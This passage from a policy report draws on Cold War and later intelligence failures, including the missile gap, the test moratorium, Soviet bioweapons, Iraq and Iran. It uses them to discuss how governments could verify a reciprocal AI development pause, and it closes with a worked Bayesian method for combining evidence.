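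| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75 to 125 | About 250 | Agreed | 205 to 235 a year later |

(The 1957 row counts missiles and the others count launchers. The forecasts for mid-1961 appear in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the 205 to 235 is an October 1963 forecast for mid-1964, which the State Department has published.)

The Army and Navy had the best record, but even their forecast for mid-1961 was more than ten times too high.

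John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. He won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue might have decided the election, but nobody can show that the missile gap did. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that he saw no gap. The remark leaked, and the White House disowned it.

### Corona and the September 1961 estimate

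To disprove the missile gap, the agencies had to show that there were no launch sites anywhere in the world's largest country. The first Soviet ICBM was so large that analysts thought the Soviet Union could deploy it only near a railway, so they could search along the rail lines. But Eisenhower allowed only six U-2 flights deep into Soviet territory in the 32 months after October 1957, and a Soviet missile brought down the last of them on 1 May 1960.

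Corona, the first American photographic satellite, replaced the U-2. It first succeeded in August 1960, after 13 failures, and that one mission brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

The agencies changed their minds at different times. The contents page of the CIA (1961) estimate from that June lists separate positions for the State Department and for the Army and Navy. The official figure was 50 to 100 launchers, and a September memo published by the State Department shows individual agencies' figures ranging from "a few" to 125.

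Later that month they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many of the places they had suspected were empty. But two of the five confirmed or possible sites were in places nobody had suspected, so they set the top of the range high enough to allow for others they might have missed. Only the Air Force dissented on the numbers. In fact, the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM at a single site, Plesetsk, with four launchers.

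### Why the forecasts were too high

The most important cause was that analysts treated what the Soviet Union could build as what it intended to build. They had almost no evidence of Soviet plans and needed some basis for forecasting three years ahead. But factory capacity is only an upper limit, and a country rarely devotes every suitable factory to one weapon. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from February 1960 called it a crucial question whether Soviet leaders would think they could gain a decisive advantage by deploying missiles rapidly in 1961. Another estimate from that year, published under the same title, describes the actual testing as "orderly", not a crash programme.

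Worst-case assumptions pushed estimates in the same direction. A general planning defences may sensibly prepare for more missiles than he expects, because being unprepared would be much worse than wasting money. But the planning figure is misleading if it is also used as the best guess. Even the sceptical Army, which thought the Soviet Union had only an emergency ability to launch a few ICBMs at the start of 1960, added that for planning it was "prudent to assume" a real operational force. American anxiety may also have contributed. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a sense of Western military weakness around 1950 had led analysts to read Soviet intentions as more threatening.

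The estimators also had a stake in the results. Until the early 1960s, government rules largely left military intelligence to the armed services, whose budgets depended on the threat. The Air Force, which operated the bombers and most of the planned missiles, consistently gave the highest figures. Bird and Bird are not surprised that the service most likely to benefit exaggerated the most. This is fair, but the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to prefer low figures, and their estimates turned out to be closer to the truth. An estimator's stake in the result is a reason to check the estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is wrong.

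Khrushchev's bluff probably contributed more to the missile gap than the air display had to the bomber gap. He wanted the prestige and protection of a large missile force without paying for one. The bluff worked because the tests and Sputnik were real, which made his false claims easier to believe. Eisenhower was less impressed, and pointed out at a press conference that the Soviets also claimed to have invented the aeroplane and the telephone.

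American secrecy kept the public believing in a missile gap after some officials had good reason to doubt it. In January 1960 the Director of Central Intelligence, the defence secretary and the Air Force chief each gave the Senate a different number of deployed Soviet missiles. The Director faced very sharp questions but could not mention the U-2 flights on which his figures rested. McElroy had already warned Eisenhower that critics would not believe any reassurance without proof such as photographs.

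### What the missile gap changed

The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titan IIs and 656 missiles on Polaris submarines. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He recalled that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built many more, and that American planners prepared for such a buildup even though they had no evidence it would happen.

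Historians disagree about whether to take this at face value. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), argued that the Kennedy administration settled the final numbers after it knew the missile gap was false, and that the numbers came mostly from bargaining between the White House, the services and Congress. The journalist David Halberstam reported that McNamara told Kennedy 950 Minutemen was the fewest he could take to Congress without getting murdered, though he admitted that about half as many would do. Support for more weapons also predated the intelligence that seemed to justify them. Arms Control Wonk notes that in 1948 a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman wanted.

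The timing is strong evidence that a false estimate didn't determine the figure of 1,000, but the estimates may still have had an effect. Kennedy accelerated Minuteman and Polaris in early 1961, before the September revision, and a president who had campaigned on a missile gap would have found it awkward to build few missiles. Bird and Bird also say that the alarm of 1957 started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Eisenhower, however, read the same frightening estimates and still refused most of what the services asked for.

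The effects on arms control were mixed. Eisenhower wanted negotiations, so he kept the U-2 away from Soviet territory for 16 months. In April 1959 he approved new flights but withdrew his approval the next day, explaining that he saw no hope for the future without progress in negotiation. This restraint also deprived him of evidence that might have calmed the public. He later allowed more flights, largely to settle the missile question, but the loss of a U-2 in May 1960 wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later. No one knows whether the summit would otherwise have produced an agreement.

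Overestimating a rival can also lead a country to pass up a pause on terms that it will later wish it had taken. Bird and Bird think that the United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. A mutual freeze at that point would have preserved an American lead, but nobody seriously considered one. A senator who believed McElroy's ratio would have seen such a freeze as a promise to stay behind three to one. When the two countries did freeze their ICBM launchers in 1972, the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527, according to a declassified document on The Black Vault, and the United States had 1,054. There were other obstacles to a freeze in 1961, including Soviet hostility to inspections.

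The search for the missing missiles did leave one lasting benefit. The 1972 agreement depended on satellites like Corona to count each side's launchers.

### Forecasts that were too low

Intelligence agencies sometimes underestimate a rival, as the United States did with Soviet strategic forces for most of a decade. In a 1974 article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that American defence secretaries had presented from the early 1960s onwards with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The top of the range reached the true figure in only 9 of 51 forecasts, and the middle of the range exceeded it in only 2. His argument helped lead to the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside critics reassessed Soviet strength.

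Wohlstetter's sample is strong evidence against a general rule that forecasts are too high, though it begins after the missile gap and so doesn't show that the forecasts of 1957 to 1960 were right. The Soviet Union went from about four ICBM launchers to more than 1,500 in eleven years, and an analyst who had learned from the missile gap to discount every high forecast would have missed most of that growth. Some of the underestimates may have been overcorrections of this kind, although this is hard to prove.

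The agencies also underestimated some Soviet missiles while overestimating others. In August 1960, while forecasting hundreds of ICBMs too many, they expected Soviet medium-range missile launchers to level off at about 250. In September 1961 they thought the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 and would reach 350 to 450 within two years. The later figure includes a new missile with a longer range. These weapons could hit Europe but not the United States, and the agencies conceded that Soviet planners apparently saw a larger need for them than American analysts had supposed. The errors are better explained by American analysts expecting the Soviet Union to put its effort into weapons that threatened America than by a general tendency to exaggerate, which should have affected both kinds of missile.

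### Which of these errors could recur with AI

AI analysts can confuse capacity with intention in almost the same way, with chips in place of factories. The Army's 1957 objection also applies to AI. An analyst can calculate what a forecast would require each month and compare that with the observed rate. The earlier comparison of Z.ai's announced data centre with Huawei's chip sales was this kind of check.

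Incentives to bias estimates are at least as strong as they were in the 1950s. A company that opposes a slowdown benefits if Washington thinks China is close behind, while a company that wants to show that the US can slow down and stay ahead needs the estimated lead to be long. The armed services had to put their rival figures in one document, but AI companies don't, so a reader may see one company's estimate without those that dispute it.

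A developer seeking customers or prestige has Khrushchev's reasons to exaggerate its capabilities, whereas a developer breaking a pause would want to look weaker than it is. Analysts who have learned to discount boasts may be badly prepared for understatement. Chinese analysts face the same problem when American executives announce that their models are close to automating AI research. They have to decide whether the announcement is a warning, an advertisement or the plain truth, much as Americans had to judge Khrushchev's claims about his factory.

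Secrecy might hurt a pause more than it hurt the debate about bombers. Suppose American intelligence learned from an intercepted message that a suspicious Chinese data centre was only serving customers. The president could not publish the message without losing the source, and Congress might suspect the White House of rigging the finding, as it did with the unexplained Bison figures in 1956.

Analysts of AI have a large advantage over those who estimated Soviet missiles, because anyone can test a released model. Belief in the missile gap lasted almost four years, while government testers needed about a week to undercut headlines claiming that Kimi K3 had erased America's lead. For unreleased models, analysts are in much the same position as they were with Soviet missiles in 1960.

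Hidden AI sites are also harder to find than the missile sites Corona searched for. A missile that needs a railway has to be near one, whereas a modest AI cluster fits in an ordinary building. Failing to find such clusters would therefore be much weaker evidence of their absence than the Army had when it argued from missing launch sites.

The most serious difference between missiles and AI models is that models can be copied. Each new ICBM needed its own launcher, crew and months of construction, so once the intelligence agencies had an accurate count, they could also say that it would not rise much in the next few months. A trained model is a file, so a rival that steals one can run it on every suitable chip it already owns, and an accurate estimate of that rival's capability could become badly wrong within days.

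## Halts that intelligence misjudged

A party to a reciprocal pause has to judge whether its rival has stopped. American intelligence has a mixed record on this, as it did in the bomber and missile gaps, when analysts had to judge how many weapons a rival would build. Around 1960, it could not tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly testing nuclear weapons. It missed most of a huge Soviet biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years, believed Iraq had weapons that no longer existed, and took about four years to find out that Iran had halted its work on a bomb.

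### The nuclear test moratorium

The closest precedent for a reciprocal pause began in November 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They signed no treaty and allowed no inspections. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the Soviet Union said it would not test for as long as the Western powers did not. The talks stalled over inspections, and in December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing. France, an American ally that had made no such promise, began testing in 1960.

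American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground. In March 1961, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2* reported an expert panel's assessment of what sensors could detect and identify. The American network around the Soviet Union had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting and identifying an explosion of 5 kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT) or more in the lower atmosphere. It could usually detect underground explosions above 5 to 10 kilotons, but it had no way to identify them as nuclear.

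A better network would not have solved the problem. The United States had proposed 170 monitoring stations, 21 of them on Soviet territory. The panel estimated that even after six years, those stations would record 130 to 180 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that were at least as strong as a 5-kiloton test and could not be identified as earthquakes. To investigate one of them, inspectors would have to search 200 to 500 square kilometres, or more near a coast. A violator could also muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. In theory, this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 5-kiloton bomb shake the ground like one of about 17 tons, though the panel ignored the cost and difficulty of digging such a cavity.

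In July a second panel, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, advised President Kennedy on whether to resume testing. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* begins its answer on secret Soviet tests with "We do not know". The panel had noted some suspicious activity but found it equally compatible with technical work unrelated to nuclear tests. Such evidence should not change anyone's mind. The panel thought that three to four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union technological superiority, but that a reasonable delay in deciding would do no critical harm.

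Brown, the Pentagon's research director, agreed that nobody could determine whether the Soviet Union was testing, but he reached a different conclusion. He wrote in his *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering* that it therefore seemed "prudent to assume that they may have been doing so". The Army had used almost the same words about Soviet missiles the year before. Brown wanted to count the three to four years from November 1958, so almost three of them might already have passed. His assumption may be sensible for planning, but it turned a lack of evidence into an argument for resuming tests.

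Kennedy's advisers discussed the panel's findings on 8 August, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Panofsky emphasised that a party can always conceal tests with enough effort. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs complained about the lack of intelligence, and the Director of Central Intelligence retorted that his agencies knew much more about the Soviet stockpile than the general supposed. Kennedy said the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon. His main hesitation was the reaction at the United Nations.

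The two sides had not agreed on what counted as a test. Khrushchev had told an American negotiator that "it all depends on what you mean by testing", and American scientists were taking advantage of the same ambiguity. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, by Thorn and Westervelt, describes safety experiments at Los Alamos during the moratorium in which nuclear material barely reached a chain reaction or fell short of one. Some released a tiny amount of fission energy. After the August meeting, Kennedy authorised laboratory tests of up to one ton of TNT equivalent. The United States did not consider these violations, but a Soviet analyst who heard about them might have. An AI pause that exempts small training runs could easily lead to similar disputes.

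The Soviet Union probably did not cheat on the testing moratorium. The official list of Soviet nuclear tests that Russia published in the 1990s contains none between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961. The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, then carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, mostly in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect them.

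In a January 1961 estimate published by the State Department, American intelligence agencies considered how other countries would react if the United States resumed nuclear testing. They expected Moscow to avoid open tests at first, to protect its propaganda, and to resume them later. Nobody had asked them in that estimate what Moscow would do if the United States continued to refrain from testing.

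A week after the Soviet tests began, the agencies tried to explain them in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7*. They thought that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame, and that Moscow had probably decided to test in late July, partly to pressure the West over Berlin. If so, Moscow had decided to test openly more than a week before the meeting of 8 August, which was about secret underground tests that probably never happened. Kennedy also intended to resume testing, so Soviet leaders had been wrong only about who would go first.

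The agencies also judged that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months in case it decided to resume testing. It did not break any promise by doing so, and a rival could prepare for a training run in the same way during an AI pause.

Washington had very little warning. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, the government knew about the Soviet announcement beforehand through intelligence channels, but the telephone calls the note cites all took place on the evening of the announcement. In September the White House told the public that Moscow had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (American Presidency Project).

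The United States resumed underground testing about two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of a televised address, Kennedy conceded that the Soviet series had not by itself given Moscow nuclear superiority, but promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected holding off while staying ready to test, arguing that top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never take place. A paused AI company could also struggle to keep its best training staff, which would lengthen the restart time in the earlier calculation.

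The three governments reached an agreement in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, which they could not monitor. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In the State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, the Joint Chiefs judged that secret tests in the atmosphere or under water would run a fairly high risk of detection, depending on their size.

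### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning them. According to The New York Review of Books, the convention has no efficient way to verify compliance. The United States shut down its offensive programme, but the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own.

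*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover. Some belonged to the Academy of Sciences or to the health and agriculture ministries, and others to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. A satellite photograph of such a site might not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons, since both use fermenters, freeze-dryers and laboratories for handling dangerous germs.

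Outsiders got their best clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. American officials said publicly in 1980 that they suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was a good cover story because people do catch anthrax from meat, and outsiders could not examine the victims or find out where they had been.

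Some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He knew biological weapons well, and a memorandum he sent to Henry Kissinger in 1969 had helped bring about Nixon's decision. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city, and a few weeks of access settled an argument that had lasted for more than a decade. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and livestock had died further along the same line.

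The full size of the programme emerged only through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (now known as Ken Alibek), reached the United States in 1992. Alibek recalls in *Biohazard* that some of the best scientists he met in the West still told him that nobody could make reliable weapons by genetically altering viruses.

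Soviet leaders' public behaviour was a poor guide to whether they were complying. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers discussed the concealment while Mikhail Gorbachev was promoting openness and trying to slow the nuclear arms race. The Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Gorbachev a key memo about biological weapons on 15 May 1990. By then, Britain and the United States had begun privately confronting Moscow with what Pasechnik had told them, but the Soviets kept hiding the offensive work, including from Western experts who visited Biopreparat sites in 1991.

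The United States may have helped cause the violation. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence was "a little too clever" in deceiving the Soviet Union. He argues that double agents controlled by the United States may have falsely convinced Moscow that the Americans were secretly continuing with biological weapons after 1969.

According to The New York Review of Books, the Soviet authorities told their scientists that the United States was using the Biological Weapons Convention as a screen for its own weapons programme. At least some of those scientists believed it. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, was convinced that an American one existed until he toured American sites in December 1991 and saw that they had been out of use for years.

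But officials may not have believed what they told their scientists. The New York Review of Books offers a simpler explanation, that Moscow saw the convention as an excellent chance to gain a monopoly on biological weapons. A leader with that plan would also have told his scientists that the Americans were cheating, to make them more willing to work. The Soviet Union had been interested in such weapons since the 1920s, so it did not need planted reports to get the idea. The highest Soviet leaders approved the expansion in secret, and some of what is known about its origins comes from Biopreparat scientists who heard it from military colleagues. The deception probably strengthened an existing suspicion, but the evidence that it changed the decision is weak.

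### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq had chemical weapons and had tried to build nuclear and biological ones before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The peace terms required it to give them all up under United Nations supervision. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The White House released a public paper based on that estimate. According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), the paper became a central argument in the congressional debate about going to war.

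Much of the evidence was old. The inspectors had left in 1998, and RFE/RL reported that Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the official inquiry, said analysts had relied on assumptions dating from the Gulf War because they lacked newer information. Some of the new evidence was false, including a story about mobile germ factories invented by an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. Other evidence was ambiguous. Iraq had paid a high price for some aluminium tubes, and the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* explains that analysts took the price as a sign that the tubes were for enriching uranium. The tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets, as specialists at the Energy Department had thought likely.

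The agencies also wrote that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's programmes because Iraq worked so hard to conceal them. On that reasoning, even an empty warehouse would be evidence that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. According to the Wilson Center's account, analysts failed to ask what Iraq would look like if it had no such programmes.

Western agencies had reason to doubt that Iraq had disarmed. Inspectors had discovered after 1991 that its nuclear programme was far larger than the agencies had believed, and until 1995 Iraq denied that it had made biological weapons. That year Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. American officials later cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit, but seldom mentioned that he had also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

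Kamel was largely right. After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year. Saddam had hoped to restart some of the work once sanctions ended, and he had kept his capabilities ambiguous, partly to deter Iran. Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without outside witnesses, it could not prove they were gone.

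The official inquiry, which Silberman led with the former senator Charles Robb, reported in March 2005. It concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The inquiry examined how the agencies had reached those judgments. The New York Sun's *Circular Reasoning* points out that it was not asked to determine whether Iraq had weapons, because the Iraq Survey Group had already done that.

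It is less clear how much political pressure contributed. Walter Slocombe, a member of the commission, said it found no overt evidence of politicised assessments, but that people in government were not open to other views on Iraq's weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objects that the commission recommended pushing the agencies harder without establishing whether the White House had already pushed them too hard. An analyst who knows which answer the president expects may give it without being told to, and an inquiry would have trouble finding evidence of that.

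### Iran's halted weapons work

In 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran, and the IAEA began to investigate. In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons despite international pressure. They had nearly finished reaffirming that view in June 2007 when new intelligence arrived. According to Treverton, the analysts reassessed the old evidence alongside the new and considered whether Iran might have planted the new material. They also added an annex on other possible explanations for it. The estimate came to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes.

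In November they reversed the main finding. They now judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, so the judgment of 2005 had already been about a year and a half out of date when they made it. High confidence, as the agencies defined it, means that a judgment rests on good information or concerns a question that permits a solid answer. It does not mean certainty. Their confidence varied a good deal from one judgment to the next:

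| Judgment in November 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran's military was working on nuclear weapons until autumn 2003 | High |
| Iran halted that work in autumn 2003, for at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire weapons programme | Moderate (Energy Department and National Intelligence Council) |
| Iran had not restarted by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |
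| Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons | "We do not know" |

The agencies were more confident that Iran had stopped in 2003 than that it was still stopped in 2007. In a reciprocal pause, it matters more whether the rival is still stopped, which is usually harder to know because the latest evidence is incomplete.

Public debate focused almost entirely on the opening clause, about the halt. President George W. Bush had decided to publish the main judgments, partly because he expected them to leak. He later called the wording "eye-popping" and wrote that the estimate had a big impact, "and not a good one". Iran's president claimed a great victory, and Bush thought other governments lost interest in new sanctions. His critics took the estimate as proof that he had exaggerated the threat from Iran, as he had with Iraq. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*,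 complained that the published summary left out the evidence.

Much of the confusion came from a footnote that defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. But producing enough enriched uranium was the slowest step towards a bomb, and Iran was still working on it. The agencies had therefore hardly changed their estimate of when Iran could have enough for a weapon, probably between 2010 and 2015. A report that a rival had halted large training runs could mislead in the same way if the rival continued its other research.

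Treverton found that later information tended to confirm Iran's halt, and senior intelligence officials repeated the agencies' main findings until at least early 2012. Bush wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq. This was a reasonable suspicion, since analysts who are criticised for a false alarm have a motive to avoid another.

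The IAEA's final assessment, in December 2015, also supports the broad picture. The agency found that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003 and that some activities continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of any after 2009, and judged that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The continued work suggests that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were right to be less confident that everything had stopped. However, the assessment was a step in carrying out that year's nuclear deal, so the governments involved had reason to want the question closed.

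One criticism from 2007, which applies to any pause, was that American intelligence had needed four years to learn that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program and might also be slow to learn that Iran had restarted it. The National Intelligence Council itself was not sure that it would quickly detect a restart.

### Why the judgments went wrong

| Case | Error | Lack of access | Fixed assumptions | Deception |
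|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | No answer on secret tests; open resumption a surprise | Main cause | Officials concentrated on secret tests | Soviet Union hid its preparations |
| Soviet biological weapons | Missed violation | Main cause | Some experts doubted that such weapons were possible | Main cause |
| Iraq, 2002 | False alarm | Contributed | Main cause | Curveball's inventions; Saddam's ambiguity |
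| Iran, 2005 | False alarm, corrected in 2007 | Main cause | Contributed | Iran's earlier concealment made it hard to trust |

Better access would have helped in all four cases, but it does little for analysts who have already decided what they will find. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections before the war without finding a stockpile. The agencies did not withdraw their estimate. By contrast, new sources changed the Iran estimate because the analysts were willing to reopen a nearly finished draft. (How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to find something, which analysts can estimate.)

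The table also shows how past deception can mislead analysts after it has stopped. Iraq and Iran had both lied to inspectors, so analysts had good reason to distrust them. But a government that has stopped cheating looks much like one that is still cheating. Any developer caught breaking an AI pause would face the same difficulty once it complied again. Deleting the offending model would not solve the problem, because nobody could be sure that the developer had kept no copy. Iraq similarly could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons.

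### Why an AI pause resembles biological weapons work

A nuclear explosion sends shock waves through the ground, and one in the open air also sends radioactive debris across borders. The United States could detect most of the larger Soviet tests from outside Soviet territory, even when it could not identify them. An AI training run has no such effects, and from outside, a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers.

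Verifying an AI pause is closer to the problem that Biopreparat posed, where legitimate work used the same buildings, equipment and skills as forbidden work. In both cases the product is also easy to hide. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of anthrax from a small sample, and a developer can copy a model from a single drive. A violator can also stop work during an inspection and resume later without losing much.

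Accidents can also expose both kinds of work. The Sverdlovsk outbreak pointed to a hidden weapons programme, and the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to acknowledge an unreleased model. But OpenAI disclosed its role within days, whereas Moscow blamed tainted meat for 13 years. A developer training in breach of a pause would have more reason than OpenAI did to conceal its role.

The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowers may be slow to expose a violation. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but most knew only a small part of it, and the first senior insider defected 17 years after the convention was signed. A paused AI leader may have only months to discover a violation. Silicon Valley is much more open than the Soviet Union was, so this comparison probably overstates how long a secret would last at an American company. It may be a better guide to a project run by the Chinese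 military.

Frontier training differs from biological weapons work mainly in size. A vaccine plant can be small, but the largest training runs need hundreds of thousands of chips. Those runs are therefore more like atmospheric nuclear tests, which outsiders had a good chance of detecting. Small runs and research are more like the work at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which was harder to detect.

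Governments could pause only the AI development they can monitor, much as the 1963 test ban treaty covered only the nuclear tests that could be monitored. Such a pause would cause fewer disputes about secret violations, but it might not stop much. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests underground after signing the treaty, and they continued to develop new warheads. AI developers limited to smaller training runs would likewise have a strong incentive to get as much capability as they could from those runs.

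## Combining the evidence into one probability

A government checking whether its rival has paused may collect satellite pictures, chip counts, test scores and a few reports from informants. Some of this evidence will conflict. The leader who has to decide what to do needs a single probability, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate one.

### Bayes' rule

The rule works most simply with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or 3/7. After a new finding,

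new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. The prior is the probability of the claim before the finding.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is secretly training. It then searches satellite images, electricity records and chip purchases. Such a search would raise an alarm in 80% of real violations and in 5% of honest cases. (All these numbers are invented.)

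- If there is an alarm, the likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16. The new odds are 3/7 × 16, or about 6.9, which is a probability of 87%.
- If there is no alarm, the ratio is 20/95, or about 0.21. The new odds are about 0.09, which is a probability of 8%.

Counting cases gives the same answers. In 1,000 situations like this one, the search would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
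| Rival is training | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Rival is honest | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Share training | 87% | 8% | 30% |

The probability of a violation after the same alarm is much lower if a violation was improbable to begin with. With a prior of 5%, only 50 of the 1,000 rivals are training, and they set off 40 alarms. The 950 honest ones set off about 48. The probability of a violation after an alarm is then 46%, so the alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. People can easily mistake a 5% false-alarm rate for a 95% chance that an alarm is right.

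Two analysts with priors of 30% and 5% could therefore agree completely about the search and still report 87% and 46%. History is little help in choosing between those priors. The Soviet Union apparently kept the nuclear test moratorium and broke the biological weapons convention, and there are too few similar cases to estimate a rate of cheating reliably. An agency should therefore report the likelihood ratio as well as the final probability, so that a reader with a different prior can redo the calculation.

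The search's error rates also affect the probability of a violation. After an alarm, the false-alarm rate matters more. If that rate is really 15%, the probability falls from 87% to 70%, whereas reducing the detection rate from 80% to 60% lowers it only to 84%. After a search that finds nothing, the detection rate matters more. Reducing it to 60% raises the probability from 8% to 15%, while a false-alarm rate of 15% raises it only to 9%. An agency could estimate both rates by trying the search on data centres in its own country, where it can find out which ones are training models.

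### Reports with a common origin

An analyst with several findings can multiply the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, but only if the findings are independent. Suppose the alarm has raised the analyst's probability from 5% to 46%. An informant who is as reliable as the search, and knows nothing about it, then reports a secret training run. Multiplying the odds by 16 again raises the probability to 93%. But if the informant only heard about the alarm from a careless official, the probability stays at 46%.

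The error from treating copied reports as independent grows quickly with the number of reports. Suppose five news outlets report a secret training run, and one such report would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Treating them as independent gives a ratio of 3^5 = 243, which raises a 30% prior to 99%. If four of the outlets copied the first, the correct ratio is still 3 and the probability is 56%. For each further report, the analyst should ask how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the earlier reports. Newspapers repeat striking stories whether or not they are true, so for a copied story the answer is close to 1.

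Shared data is harder to notice than a shared rumour. A ministry might conclude that a rival has enough chips for a secret training run, a think tank might conclude that many of the rival's chips are missing, and a newspaper might report that the rival's stock has doubled. If all three relied on the same smuggling estimate, an error in it would make them all wrong. Published counts of China's smuggled chips already overlap in this way, since Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both drew on work by the Center for a New American Security.

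Different methods can also share a weakness. Baker and colleagues think that each of their six verification methods could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. But a government that chose loyal staff and rehearsed them might defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so if both methods find nothing, that is less reassuring than two independent negative results would be.

Analysts can trace reports to a common origin only if they see each other's sources. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, November 2026) reported that sharing across the federal government and with Congress had slowed and sometimes temporarily stopped. It cited eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. If two American agencies each had a report from the same Chinese engineer and did not share their sources, the White House might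 count that engineer's information twice.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Bayes' rule also shows how much a failed search should reassure anyone. If the search detects a share d of violations and raises false alarms in a share f of honest cases, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is (1 − d)/(1 − f). With a prior of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the results are:

| Chance of detecting a violation | Probability of a violation after finding nothing |
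|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 5% | 30% |

The first row might describe a search for a very large site, and the third a search for a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary office building. In the last row, the search raises an alarm equally often whether or not the rival is cheating, so its result doesn't change the probability that the rival is cheating.

Finding nothing should not make a violation seem more likely unless honest rivals set off more alarms than cheats do. American analysts came close to this error over Iraq when they took a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Good concealment is a reason to use a lower value of d, which moves the estimated probability back towards the prior but not above it.

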